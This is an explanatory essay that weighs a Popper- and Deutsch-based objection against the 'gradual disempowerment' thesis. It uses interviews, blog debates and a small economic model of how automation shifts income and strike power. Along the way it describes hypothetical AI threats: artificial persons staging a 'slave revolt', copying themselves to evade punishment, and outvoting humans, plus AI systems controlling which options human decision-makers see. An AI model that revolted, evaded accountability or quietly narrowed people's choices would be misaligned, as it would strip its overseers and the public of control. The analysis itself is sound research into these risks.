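# Can gradual disempowerment happen through AI systems that are not creative persons?

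## Background: creative persons, open societies and gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, as AI replaces people in running them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) presents this as an alternative to the more familiar scenario in which a machine suddenly seizes power. One reply draws on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. According to this reply, an AI system is either a tool, in which case people remain indispensable, or a creative being like a human, in which case it would join human society and help correct that society's mistakes. On this view, neither kind would push humanity aside. The question is whether AI systems that never create an idea of their own could still leave people without influence.

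Popper seems to have left no view of AI. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a 2024 interview with Naval, Deutsch could not recall Popper saying anything specific about it. The reply is therefore constructed from Popper's theories of knowledge and democracy and Deutsch's account of what a person is.

### Conjecture and criticism

Popper thought that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People guess at explanations, look for errors in them and discard those that fail. For example, a gardener whose tomato plants have yellow leaves guesses that the plants are dry and waters them more. The leaves get yellower, so she drops that guess and guesses instead that the roots are sitting in water. She digs, finds the soil sodden and adds drainage, and the leaves recover. Her second guess has survived a test, but it hasn't been proved. A neighbour may point out that the weather turned warm the same week,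 and she could answer by leaving one bed undrained next time and comparing.

Popper denied that the gardener could have derived her explanation from the leaves. Yellow leaves fit any number of explanations, and she had to invent one before she knew what to look for. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy*, repeat the usual example: no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes the claim. Popper also held that more white swans do not even make the claim more probable. Velthoven and Marcus side with Popper, but admit that the ideas he opposed have been far more successful in academia than his. The Popperian reply relies mostly on the less contested half of his account, which concerns guessing and finding mistakes. A guess can come from anywhere, even a hunch, and is open to criticism whatever its origin.

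The same process applies well beyond science. Error correction, in the broad sense, means both noticing that a policy, price, rule or belief is wrong and changing it. For example, a tenant who notices the sodden soil but has no say over the drains can't correct the error.

### The open society

Popper applied this theory of knowledge to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In an open society, institutions let people criticise and replace policies and rulers without violence. In a closed society, custom and authority are beyond question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper's ancient example of an open society was democratic Athens, whose citizens began to examine their own values and institutions. His example of a closed society was Sparta, which had rigid censorship and strict limits on contact with foreigners.

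Popper (1988) argued in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for The Economist, that political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule. He asked instead how people can set up a state so that they can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Meeting this test does not require wise voters, and Popper said that a majority can be wrong about the most important matters. He also thought that in a democracy the government rules, not the people, though the people can dismiss it.

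He also did not equate democracy with whatever the majority wants, because a democracy has to limit the powers of the rulers it elects. In a passage from the 1945 book, quoted in Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010), he imagined everyone under six feet tall voting that everyone over six feet should pay all the taxes.

Voters can correct a government's mistakes by dismissing it only if they know whom to blame. Popper objected to proportional representation mainly because it tends to produce coalitions, whose partners can blame each other. Election day then stops being what he wanted it to be, a "Day of Judgment" on a government's record. He also remarked in passing that civil servants are difficult, if not impossible, to hold accountable for what they do. His test was for governments, and he never claimed that it solved this problem for the offices beneath them.

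Voting out a government is also too crude a remedy for most mistakes, such as a badly drafted rule or a benefit that misses the people it was meant for. For these, Popper recommended what he called "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers pick a concrete problem such as unemployment or poverty, change one institution at a time, watch what happens and adjust. He contrasted this with "utopian" engineering, the attempt to remodel a whole society from a blueprint.

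Popper preferred small reforms more because people can learn from them than out of caution. Every reform has unintended effects. If a government changes twenty things at once and life gets worse, no one can tell which change caused it. But a city that raises parking charges in a single district can compare that district with the next one and lower the charges again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper also thought that grand plans concentrate power in a few hands. He thought the rulers who hold it grow hostile to public criticism and then lack the reports they would need to find out that the plan is failing.

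Popper's followers have tried to extend his test. Kuypers, in an essay on it, points out that a decision-making body can avoid violence and still be slow, wasteful or poorly informed, and proposes also counting the cost of replacement. A country with free elections could then pass Popper's original test but fall short of this stricter standard because it corrects its mistakes badly.

### Creative persons and optimisers

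Deutsch based his account of what a person is on Popper's account of knowledge. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argued that anything that thinks, whether biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way, by making creative guesses and creatively criticizing them. He therefore called all such beings "people". A creative person, in this sense, is any being that can create new explanations without limit and choose its own problems. Deutsch also calls such a being a "universal explainer".

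Deutsch told Naval that being universal means being able to get to any idea and then criticise it. He compared this with biological evolution, which can reach a new design only through a chain of small changes, each of which has to produce a living organism. An aircraft engineer driving to work, by contrast, can have the wild idea that wings should be made of paper, and reject it without building anything.

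Any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other. Deutsch concluded that a human brain can therefore think anything an artificial person can, given enough time and memory, so there are no higher and lower kinds of person.

Deutsch calls an artificial person an AGI, short for artificial general intelligence. Companies that build AI tend to use the same term for a system that matches people across most tasks, but such a system could still fall outside Deutsch's definition. He uses "AI" alone for a program that does a set task, and regards it as nearly the opposite of an AGI. He told the Dutch research organisation TNO that an AI has to be obedient, whereas people, especially creative people, are fundamentally disobedient (TNO, *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI*, 2022).

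His favourite example is the chess engine, whose goal is always checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree of possible continuations is too large to search completely, so programmers since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 have made engines stronger by increasingly restricting the search to branches likely to reach that goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess too, but it could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game, or refuse to play. Deutsch concludes that no one can specify in advance what counts as a successful output for an AGI, and that the standard technique of setting an objective and training a program to meet it will never produce an AGI.

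The gardener example comes partly from Deutsch, who contrasted gardening with mental arithmetic in Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025. Adding 357 to 753 has a well-defined objective, and he called it mindless even when a person does it. Gardeners have no fixed idea of what the garden should be and work it out as they go. The woman with the yellow tomato leaves might cure them, or she might decide that planting tomatoes was a mistake and dig a pond instead.

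A chess engine is an optimiser, meaning a system that selects outputs by a score or rule that it does not question. Optimisers can still be powerful and useful. Chess engines beat every human player, although they never consider whether to play. Deutsch puts large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the AI side of his line, but he told Sana that they let him write perhaps twice as fast and that he hopes they will go much further.

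Deutsch has given two answers, somewhat in tension, about what would persuade him that a program had general intelligence. He told Sana that the evidence would come from outside the machine, from a theory that explained what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property must have it. But according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he also accepted a behavioural test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He agreed that it would be convincing evidence if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the solution. This test covers the model's choice of problem as well as its solution, which fits his view that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations.

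### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with societal systems, meaning large arrangements, such as an economy, a state or a culture, that produce outcomes no single person chose. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well because people influence them both explicitly and implicitly. People use explicit influence on purpose, as when they vote, strike, sue or boycott. They have implicit influence because the systems cannot run without their work, taxes, purchases or obedience. For example, a state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to run schools, even if no one votes on schools. As AI systems take over the work, people's implicit influence shrinks. This can weaken their explicit influence too, since a strike does an employer little harm if software can do the strikers' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could continue,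 without any AI system plotting or even seeking power, until people could no longer command resources or affect outcomes and could not regain the ability to do so.

### Tools, persons and the disputed step

Defenders of the Popperian reply first ask whether a given AI system is a creative person. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that persons are universal explainers, that language models only remix what they have absorbed, and that people who fear there is a mind inside these models therefore misunderstand what a mind is. On the Popperian view, a system that is not a person is a tool, and tools still need people because only people can create new explanations. Deutsch adds an argument about economic value. A system that is a person should have full rights and membership of the open society, where it can criticise and be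 criticised like anyone else.

Deutsch's 2019 essay addresses the fear of rogue AGIs and what he calls the "robot apocalypse", in which an artificial mind turns on its makers. Someone who takes gradual disempowerment seriously can accept his whole classification, agree that every AI system now in use is a tool, and still object that tools are enough to do the harm if competition rewards firms for installing them and budgets reward government agencies for doing the same. A firm can use an optimiser to set its prices, an agency can use one to decide claims, and a media company can use one to choose what its audience sees, without any of these programs having to want or explain anything.

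The two sides therefore disagree about where human influence comes from. If it rests on the ability to create explanations, an optimiser cannot take it away, but if much of it rests on ordinary work that other people need, an optimiser can take that part away by doing the work.

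## The Popperian reply: tools leave people in charge, and persons join the argument

No follower of Popper or Deutsch seems to have published an answer to gradual disempowerment by name. Anyone who wants the reply has to assemble it from what Deutsch and others have written about AI risk in general. Much of that material is older than the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and concerns rogue AGIs instead. Put as strongly as possible, the reply has six premises and a conclusion:

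1. An AI system either can create new explanations without limit, which makes it a creative person, or cannot create them at all, which makes it a tool.
2. Economies, states and cultures need a steady supply of new explanations, both to produce anything new and to correct their errors.
3. Tools cannot supply new explanations, so a society that runs on tools still needs people.
4. People keep influence over whatever cannot do without them.
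5. An artificial person can understand whatever a human can, and the reverse, so each can persuade the other.
6. An open society that gives artificial persons full rights gains more critics, and its human members lose no influence.
7. Therefore neither tools nor artificial persons disempower humanity.

Defenders tend to leave the fourth premise unstated, but the argument fails without it because being needed would not protect anyone. Kulveit and colleagues themselves rely on a similar premise in their account of implicit influence.

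### The trading machine and the smartphone

In *AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, a January 2022 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on the power of tools. Patel imagined training a neural network on financial history and asking it to make a trillion dollars on the stock market. Such a program would have a narrow goal and not be a person, but it would give its owner a great deal of power.

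Deutsch answered that the power would come from the owner's idea. He said that whoever invented the paperclip could have made a fortune from it, and no one would credit the paperclip. He then imagined a "dumb arbitrage machine", which profits from price differences by finding trades too complicated for anyone else to look for. He thought the value lay in the owner's idea of how to search.

Patel objected that this fitted the chess engines of the 1990s better than newer programs such as AlphaZero, which learned to win from an almost blank network. If a blank network worked out the trades, the credit would seem to belong to the AI. Deutsch replied that this was possible in chess but not in the economy, where creativity creates the value. Arbitrage can capture some value by taking opportunities that other people had found too expensive to pursue. But most value, he said, comes from new knowledge,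 as when somebody thinks a smartphone would be good to have while most people think it won't work. In his view, the only kind of AI that could have that idea is an artificial person.

The smartphone is a good example for Deutsch, because decades of telephone companies' share prices contain no description of a phone that nobody has made. But his claim is about where value originates, while gradual disempowerment is about who ends up with it. He conceded that skimming can make the machine's owner a lot of money, and a trillion skimmed dollars would buy as many newspapers and lobbyists as a trillion earned by invention. Most people are not paid for ideas like the smartphone. They assemble, sell, insure and repair phones, using knowledge that someone else created. A formal model could test how much of an economy's output depends on new ideas, but even if Deutsch is entirely right, the wages for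 this other work could still disappear.

### Displacement without creativity

Richard Meadows accepts much of Deutsch's picture but still expects this kind of displacement. In *Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer* (2025), a post on his blog The Deep Dish, he argued that current methods will not produce an artificial person, but that machines can still flood the market with cheap labour. Rising demand would offset only part of this. Meadows pays an accountant to do one tax return a year, and he would not buy ten if the price fell to a tenth.

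Meadows expects most people to find other work eventually, as they did when farming stopped employing nine people in ten. But he thinks some people will suffer along the way, and that a lot depends on how fast the change happens. He also imagines a medical chatbot doing a family doctor's work, with the doctor kept on only because patients need someone to sue for malpractice.

So a machine does not have to be a person to displace people. A defender of the inference has to add that displaced people will move into work that only persons can do. The best support for this is Deutsch's view that everyone is a universal explainer. Patel had asked him about a survey in which more than a fifth of Americans fell into the lowest level of literacy and could not, for instance, total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such people lack knowledge, not capacity. A couple of generations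 back, many of his relatives had to migrate to a very alien place, and they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. By the same reasoning, an accountant who has lost their job can create explanations as well as anyone else.

Deutsch also gave Patel a less encouraging example. Brett Hall, a populariser of his ideas, would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch says that nothing in Hall's brain prevents it, but that he never will because he doesn't want it enough to go through learning it. The ability to learn is clearly not enough, and the accountant also needs time, money and someone willing to pay for the new skill. A society that needs new explanations also doesn't need them from everybody, so humanity could be indispensable even though almost no individual was. A few thousand inventors might come up with all of the next century's equivalents of the smartphone, while everyone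 else lived on what the owners of the machines chose to pass on.

In a follow-up post, *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, Meadows quoted a reader, Sonnie Bailey, who worries more about systems "without agency or creativity" than about artificial minds. Bailey's main example is engineered disease. An AI system that makes a dangerous pathogen easier to build needs no intentions of its own, because a malicious or careless person supplies them. A person remains in charge of the tool, so this is misuse rather than gradual disempowerment. But it refutes any version of the reply that treats a lack of creativity as a guarantee of safety.

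Deutsch regards the safety of tools as ordinary engineering. He used the example of driverless cars in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker hosted and published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He said the public argues about how much safer than human drivers the cars must be, perhaps ten or a hundred times, and engineers then build to that standard. He expects such cars to kill some people, as early steam locomotives did, but claims that people will notice the harm tools do, argue about it and fix it.

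This is probably the best defence of tools, and it works well for cars because a crash has a date, a place and a victim, but a gradual loss of bargaining power has none of these. Someone also has to understand a system well enough to find its faults. *The Open Society and its AI* (2024), an essay that also draws on Popper, instead fears software because people lack this understanding. Large programs are too complex for one person to understand, so companies divide them among small teams, and no individual understands how the whole system works.

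### Is every AI system either a tool or a person?

The reply also requires that there be nothing between tools and persons. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this on behalf of critical rationalism, the usual name for Popper's philosophy. Washing machines contain general-purpose chips because it is cheaper to make a universal computer and program it than to make one that can only run a washing machine. Similarly, the post argues, guessing and criticising works on any problem, and a designer would have to do extra work to confine it to a few. It concludes that anything that can create some knowledge can create any knowledge, and that a system gains this ability all at once. On this view AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is not partway to being a person, because its programmers supplied the creativity.

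A commenter replied by citing Adam and Eve, two automated laboratory systems that generate hypotheses about yeast, design experiments that could refute as many of them as possible, and run the experiments. The commenter says later versions found new information about a number of genes. This looks a lot like conjecture and criticism in one small field. A defender of the Popperian reply could say that the designers had already decided what kinds of guesses the machines could make. Determining whether more recent AI systems create knowledge in a fuller sense requires evidence, which the analogy with washing machines doesn't provide.

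Even if the jump is real, the category "not a creative person" is broader than "tool", because a tool has a user. Meadows separates three attributes that the reply treats as one: intelligence (solving a broad range of problems), agency (pursuing goals of one's own) and creativity in Deutsch's sense. A chatbot has intelligence without agency or creativity, and an amoeba has agency with hardly any intelligence. Something could therefore be intelligent and pursue its own goals without being creative.

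Deutsch told Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest finds its way around trees it has never seen by using a program inherited in its genes, without any creativity. The wolf is not a creative person, but it isn't anyone's tool either. An automated purchasing system that keeps placing orders after everyone who understood it has left the company is similar, though it has less agency. Premise 1 holds if "tool" just means "anything that is not a creative person", but then calling something a tool does not imply that anyone controls it.

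Pinker proposed a different intermediate case, a system that is both creative and obedient. He argued that goals are separate from knowledge, so an AI system could invent melodies or cures without wanting freedom. Deutsch thinks such a system is impossible. He said that if you had asked people in 1900 how to generate electricity in 2000, none of them would have said that the answer depended on the properties of the uranium atom. A machine built so that it could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. No one knows in advance which ideas a problem will need, so any idea we forbid may be one the machine needs to solve it.

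Pinker granted that the machine would need unlimited knowledge but asked why it would need unlimited goals. Deutsch answered that a creative machine has to decide whether to pursue steam, electrochemistry or solar energy, and for that it needs values it can change. This shows that an inventor must be free to revise its plans, but it is less clear that it must be free to abandon the task. A chemist can discard all her ideas about batteries without asking whether her company should make them. If a machine could be creative in this way, it would supply new explanations to whoever owned it, and people would lose the role that the reply says they cannot lose. Deutsch's denial that a machine can be both creative and obedient therefore matters more to the reply than his remarks about trading machines.

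Telling a tool from a person is also difficult in practice. A blog post, *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, argues that no independent test separates a universal explainer from a good mimic, because a defender can always dismiss the output as mimicry. This is a little unfair to Deutsch, who accepted Sam Altman's proposed test. But mistaking a person for a tool, or the reverse, would be serious, since he thinks a tool should obey and a person should be free.

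### Artificial persons as fellow citizens

In his 2012 Aeon essay *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch set out what freedom would involve for an AGI. He thinks that denying an AGI personhood because it is made of silicon would be racism, and that taking away the computer it runs on would be murder, or at least false imprisonment. He says that "programming" an AGI once it is running would be education, and also debate, since it could answer back. His 2019 essay compares creating an AGI to raising a child.

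He has a practical reason for this as well as a moral one. He told Pinker that forcing artificial persons to work would lead to a slave revolt, which he considers the most plausible route to an AI catastrophe. He also said that creating an artificial person without the means to join society would be a crime against humanity as well as against the new person, because joining society is the only known way to keep such a being from becoming immoral. This does not always work, but he roughly estimates that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society.

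The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that anyone could punish a being that can back itself up. Deutsch replied that copying is expensive, because a running copy needs hardware and has to share the original's possessions. He added that courts could fine an artificial criminal, which would reduce its access to resources. He compared making a copy to take the blame with a gang boss sending out underlings, which the law already has remedies for. He also thinks that people keep their promises mainly for reasons other than fear of punishment, and he expects the same of artificial people who grow up among decent citizens.

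Meadows agrees that an artificial person would be a universal explainer like us, and that it could teach us whatever it knew. He disagrees with Deutsch about how much its speed matters. Human serial killers and dictators are universal explainers too, and they do great harm even though a good argument could in principle persuade them. After hearing from his readers, Meadows concluded that a mind thinking at a fraction of the speed of light might pose a far greater threat than any human child, and that caution was reasonable.

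Deutsch calls this worry a fallacy, because the technology that speeds up artificial thought will speed up human thought too. The hosts of the Increments podcast, who share many of his views, disagreed about it when Meadows joined them. One host, Vaden, argued that a person with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon, and that experiments are the bottleneck. No one knows for certain why people sleep, for example, and even a very fast thinker would have to recruit participants and build apparatus to find out. His co-host, Ben Chugg, replied that people still do most of their creative thinking in their own heads, at "the speed of meat". He asked what would happen if a copy of Earth were populated by silicon people who thought at close to the speed of light, and Vaden agreed that the two societies would rapidly diverge. Meadows sided with Chugg. He added that a Popperian ought to expect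 a lot from thinking alone, and that an artificial person who had read every book could get a long way before needing another experiment.

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* contains a better defence than the laptop argument. It holds that hardware speed doesn't directly determine how fast someone creates knowledge. Even now, people don't use all their brains' computing power, often because a bad idea blocks a good one. Artificial minds would inherit bad ideas from human culture and get stuck in the same way. This is a fair reason to doubt that a mind running a million times faster would make discoveries a million times faster.

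The argument does less to show that slower people would keep their influence. Many decisions in an open society have deadlines. If residents have thirty days to object to a plan for a new power station, and an artificial person can read the plan and write a thousand pages of comments in a morning, the residents may be able to understand every page and still have no effect on the decision. Deutsch's remedy is to give them the same speed. That may be possible one day, but someone would have to invent the technology, and the residents would have to be able to afford it.

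The possible number of artificial people raises a similar problem. In *Creative Blocks* Deutsch asked whether identical copies of an artificial person should have one vote or many, and what would happen if a rogue programmer created billions of artificial people. He wrote that they would all have rights, but left open whether they would all get the vote. If they did, humans could be outvoted in every election by fellow citizens who had done nothing wrong. His later point about the cost of hardware suggests that this would not happen quickly, but it sets no upper limit on the number of artificial people. So the sixth premise is false if it means that humans would keep their present share of influence. Deutsch could answer that people would still be governing themselves and that it shouldn't matter what they are made of. Someone who shares Kulveit and colleagues' concern for human influence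 need not accept that answer.

### A long period in which creativity gave people no influence

Deutsch's own account of prehistory is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise, that people keep influence over whatever cannot do without them. In the 2019 essay he argues that early humans were fully creative for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress. Their cultures needed creativity, because children cannot learn a language or a craft without guessing what other people mean. But the ideas that lasted were those each generation copied faithfully, which required people to suppress anything new. By adulthood, Deutsch writes, people "had in effect been reduced to AIs". Their culture depended on their creativity but gave them hardly any say in how they lived. Deutsch attributes this arrangement to selection among ideas, similar to the selection of genes, and does not suggest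 that anyone designed it.

Deutsch thinks that the Enlightenment changed this by establishing what Popper called traditions of criticism, and that an open society is the only stable kind. He also holds that only human action can suppress innovation in human minds without killing the people, so software alone could not do it. But if a manager's job depends on a software-generated score and she therefore rejects every proposal that would lower it, her rejections are human action.

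## The gradual disempowerment argument: what must AI be able to do?

Defenders of the Popperian reply sort AI systems by whether they can create explanations. Kulveit and colleagues care more about how much human work the systems can take over. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
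2. People keep these systems serving them through both explicit and implicit influence.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
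6. If enough of them drift at once, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

These claims require very different kinds of AI. The first two describe societies before AI, so they require none. The fourth requires only narrow automation, meaning software that does one kind of task, and the fifth requires nothing more. The third and sixth require AI that does most human work. None explicitly requires AI that creates explanations, though the sixth may depend on it.

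### What keeps societies serving people

The claims about present-day societies can also be disputed. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether societal systems serve people even fairly well. It cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 American policy issues from 1981 to 2002. They concluded that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lose. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection in a footnote, where they deny that existing systems fully satisfy anyone or are just. They argue only that AI threatens whatever alignment exists.

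A country could do badly in Gilens and Page's analysis and still pass Popper's test, since its voters could dismiss a government. But if Gilens and Page are right, voting gave ordinary Americans rather little influence over policy long before AI, so something else must explain why the United States served them as well as it did.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them. Freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth, he said in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025, and "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Deutsch credits traditions of criticism with much of the same progress. The two explanations lead to different predictions about states that can fund themselves without their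 citizens. Kulveit pointed to authoritarian oil states in an interview for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* in October 2026.

### Past machines and AI that does most human work

For the third claim, Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that can replace people in nearly all cognitive work, not just many narrow tools added together. They contrast this AI with the narrow automation of the past. A power loom took over weaving, but the mill owner still needed people to mend the looms, keep the accounts and sell the cloth, and the weavers' children could learn to do these things. Each new machine left most thinking to people. AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave the weavers' descendants with far fewer jobs to move into.

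The third claim holds for a whole society only if this assumption is true. When a state replaces its clerks with software, the clerks lose their bargaining power. But if the state still needs nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, people in general keep theirs, and the state has good reason to look after its population.

A partial version of the process could begin much earlier. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey announced that his company Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer workers, but more than half the staff stayed (Benjamin Jones, *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, 2026). *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will probably compete with others who use AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI systems. If people with AI assistants are more efficient than people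 working alone, but their work fits human values less well, important work could start to drift away from those values while people still do much of it.

Deutsch can challenge the assumption about cognitive work. If "nearly all cognitive work" includes inventing things and explaining them, a system that can do it is a person by his definition, and the question becomes how it would live among us. If it excludes them, people are still needed for that work. Anyone arguing that gradual disempowerment can happen without artificial persons therefore has to accept that some human work will survive, and show that it would not protect most people.

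### Drift without a plan

None of the six claims requires AI that seeks power. CBS News illustrates this with an imaginary hammer company whose owner knows the workers and their families and would like to keep them. A competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and cheaper, customers buy the cheapest hammers, and the owner has to buy the robots too or close. Market pressure causes this without the owner or the robots wanting anyone to lose influence. Being able to question orders would not make the robots better at making hammers.

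Duvenaud expects the same pressure even where everybody would prefer to keep people in charge. Once machines are clearly better surgeons, he said, a hospital that let a human operate would look as irresponsible as one that let a child operate. He also thinks transaction costs could keep people out of work they could still do at some wage. Comparative advantage, the economists' principle that even a less productive worker has something worth trading, implies that such a wage always exists. But employers today don't want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour, and he thinks firms built around AI could come to see adults similarly.

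The same thing can happen to decisions. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, a question-and-answer piece published by Homeland Security News Wire in July 2026, RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux described three ways people could lose control of decisions. An organisation can automate people out of a decision, or it can effectively give AI systems a vote. In the third, subtler way, which he calls agenda control, people still choose, but only among options that an AI system has selected, and they never learn what it left out. A program that ranks job applicants and passes the top five to a hiring committee has this kind of control over the committee, and it doesn't need to understand what a job is.

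The fourth claim, about bad incentives, requires the least of AI. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its makers know what they are doing, but makers who switch to long educational videos lose their audience. Giving every video maker an obedient AI assistant wouldn't help, because each assistant would help its user compete for the same viewers. A program that tests a thousand headlines an hour makes the problem worse even though it doesn't understand any of them.

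Kulveit and colleagues support the claim that failures spread by pointing out that economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, which in turn alter the economy. A haulage firm that replaces its drivers can use some of the wages it saves to pay human lobbyists to push for looser rules on driverless lorries. Meanwhile, the drivers' union, which used to lobby against such rules, has lost its members' dues.

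### How much protection does the remaining work give?

A small economic model can show what the surviving human work is worth. Suppose that an economy's output, Y, comes from automated work, A, and creative human work, H:

Y = [bA^r + (1−b)H^r]^(1/r)

Here b, between 0 and 1, is the weight of automated work in production, and r, which is below 1, describes how easily either kind of work can replace the other. Economists measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution, which in this model is 1/(1−r). The elasticity is 0.5 at r = −1, where neither kind of work can produce much without the other, and 2 at r = 0.5, where each can largely replace the other.

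Suppose also that competition pays each kind of work what its last unit adds to output. The last unit of H adds (1−b)H^(r−1)Y^(1−r). Multiplying this by H gives the total income of creative workers, and dividing by Y gives their share:

H's share = (1−b)H^r / [bA^r + (1−b)H^r]

The table shows what happens with b = 0.5 and H fixed at 1 as automated work becomes more plentiful.

| Automated work (A) | Output, r = −1 | H's share, r = −1 | Output, r = 0.5 | H's share, r = 0.5 |
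|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 4.3 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 99% | 30.3 | 9% |

In an architect's office, for example, the effect of more drafting on designers depends on whether clients will accept standard plans. If every building needs an original design, a tenfold increase in drafting makes drafting cheap, but designers become the bottleneck and receive most of the money. If clients will accept a standard plan when it is cheap enough, more drafting takes business from the designers.

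The case with r = −1 supports Deutsch. When automated work increases tenfold, its owners earn only about a third of what they did before, while the creative workers' income more than triples. This is close to what he told Patel about the trading machine. Something similar happened with computers. They have spread into almost every kind of work, but information technology still accounts for only a few per cent of value added, because its prices fell so fast.

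With r = 0.5, the creative workers' share falls by half, but their income doubles because output grows so much. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives separate thresholds for the share and the wage in a larger model, where more AI lowers labour's share once the elasticity exceeds 1 but lowers the wage only once it exceeds about 3.

Income is only a rough guide to implicit influence, because workers' power to strike depends on what happens when they stop working. With r = −1, output drops to zero if H does, however many machines there are. With r = 0.5, a strike by every creative worker cuts output by 75% when A is 1, 42% when A is 10 and 17% when A is 100. In this second economy, creative workers get richer as A grows, even though their threat to strike gets weaker.

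Much depends on r, and the evidence seems to favour Deutsch. The economists Jones and Tonetti found that accounting for past growth requires an elasticity of substitution between tasks well below 1, which corresponds to a negative r. They call the tasks that machines do badly "weak links", which hold back output even after most other tasks have been automated. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones explains this much as Deutsch might. He writes that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

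Still, Jones and Tonetti measured substitution among tasks of all kinds, and H in the model can stand for any work that machines can't do, creative or otherwise. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers a case in which machines do all the cognitive work but one essential physical task resists automation. Under its assumptions, workers permanently keep a fixed positive share of income. The task could be repairing pipes or lifting patients, which many more people can do than can invent a battery. This is an odd result for the Popperian reply, because people are safe here for a reason unrelated to explanations.

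It also depends on robots staying clumsy. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this objection to Jones's forecasts of slow growth, arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. In the model, machines would then supply H as well.

According to Princeton's (2026) summary of Jones and Tonetti's work, labour's share of income goes to zero if machines eventually do every task, but capital's share goes to zero if people permanently keep some set of tasks. In a baseline case, human tasks dwindle but never disappear, and capital keeps about a third. If Deutsch is right that only persons can create explanations, people would keep some tasks, as in the second case, at least until someone builds an artificial person.

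Restrepo (2025), by contrast, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* that computers will be able to do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, computers take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but their wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Fortune (2026) noted in an article on the paper that people could keep their jobs without sharing in growth.

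Deutsch would reject Restrepo's assumption, or else say that the computers doing the inventing are people who should be paid for it. The assumption matters because, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)*, the wage share collapses only if AI can eventually automate every job.

### Who does the creative work?

Suppose Deutsch is right on every point so far, so creative work can't be automated, r is −1, and people who create explanations receive 91% of income. The model still doesn't specify how many people share that income, because H measures the amount of work, not the number of workers.

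Imagine a country of 1,000 adults, of whom ten do all the creative work and 990 do routine work. At the start, with A and H both at 1, each group earns half the national income. Then machines take over the routine work and do ten times as much of it. National income nearly doubles. The ten creative workers now receive 91% of it and the machines' owners get the remaining 9%, so each creative worker earns as much as all the owners combined. The 990 earn nothing from work, and output would not change if they all went on strike.

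The fourth premise of the Popperian reply is that people keep influence over whatever cannot do without them. This can be true in this country, where the economy depends on human creativity and the ten people who supply it could bring everything to a halt. But the fact that some people are indispensable doesn't mean that most are, and nearly everyone here has lost their implicit influence to machines that aren't creative.

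A follower of Deutsch has a good answer to this. All 990 are universal explainers, so they could learn to do creative work, and the country has a huge incentive to let them. If enough of them learned to raise H from 1 to 10, national income would rise from 1.8 to 10, and the total earnings of creative workers would rise from 1.65 to 5. Any firm or government that noticed this would want to train people, much as industrial states wanted schools. The others would also see the very high earnings of the original ten and know which work to move into.

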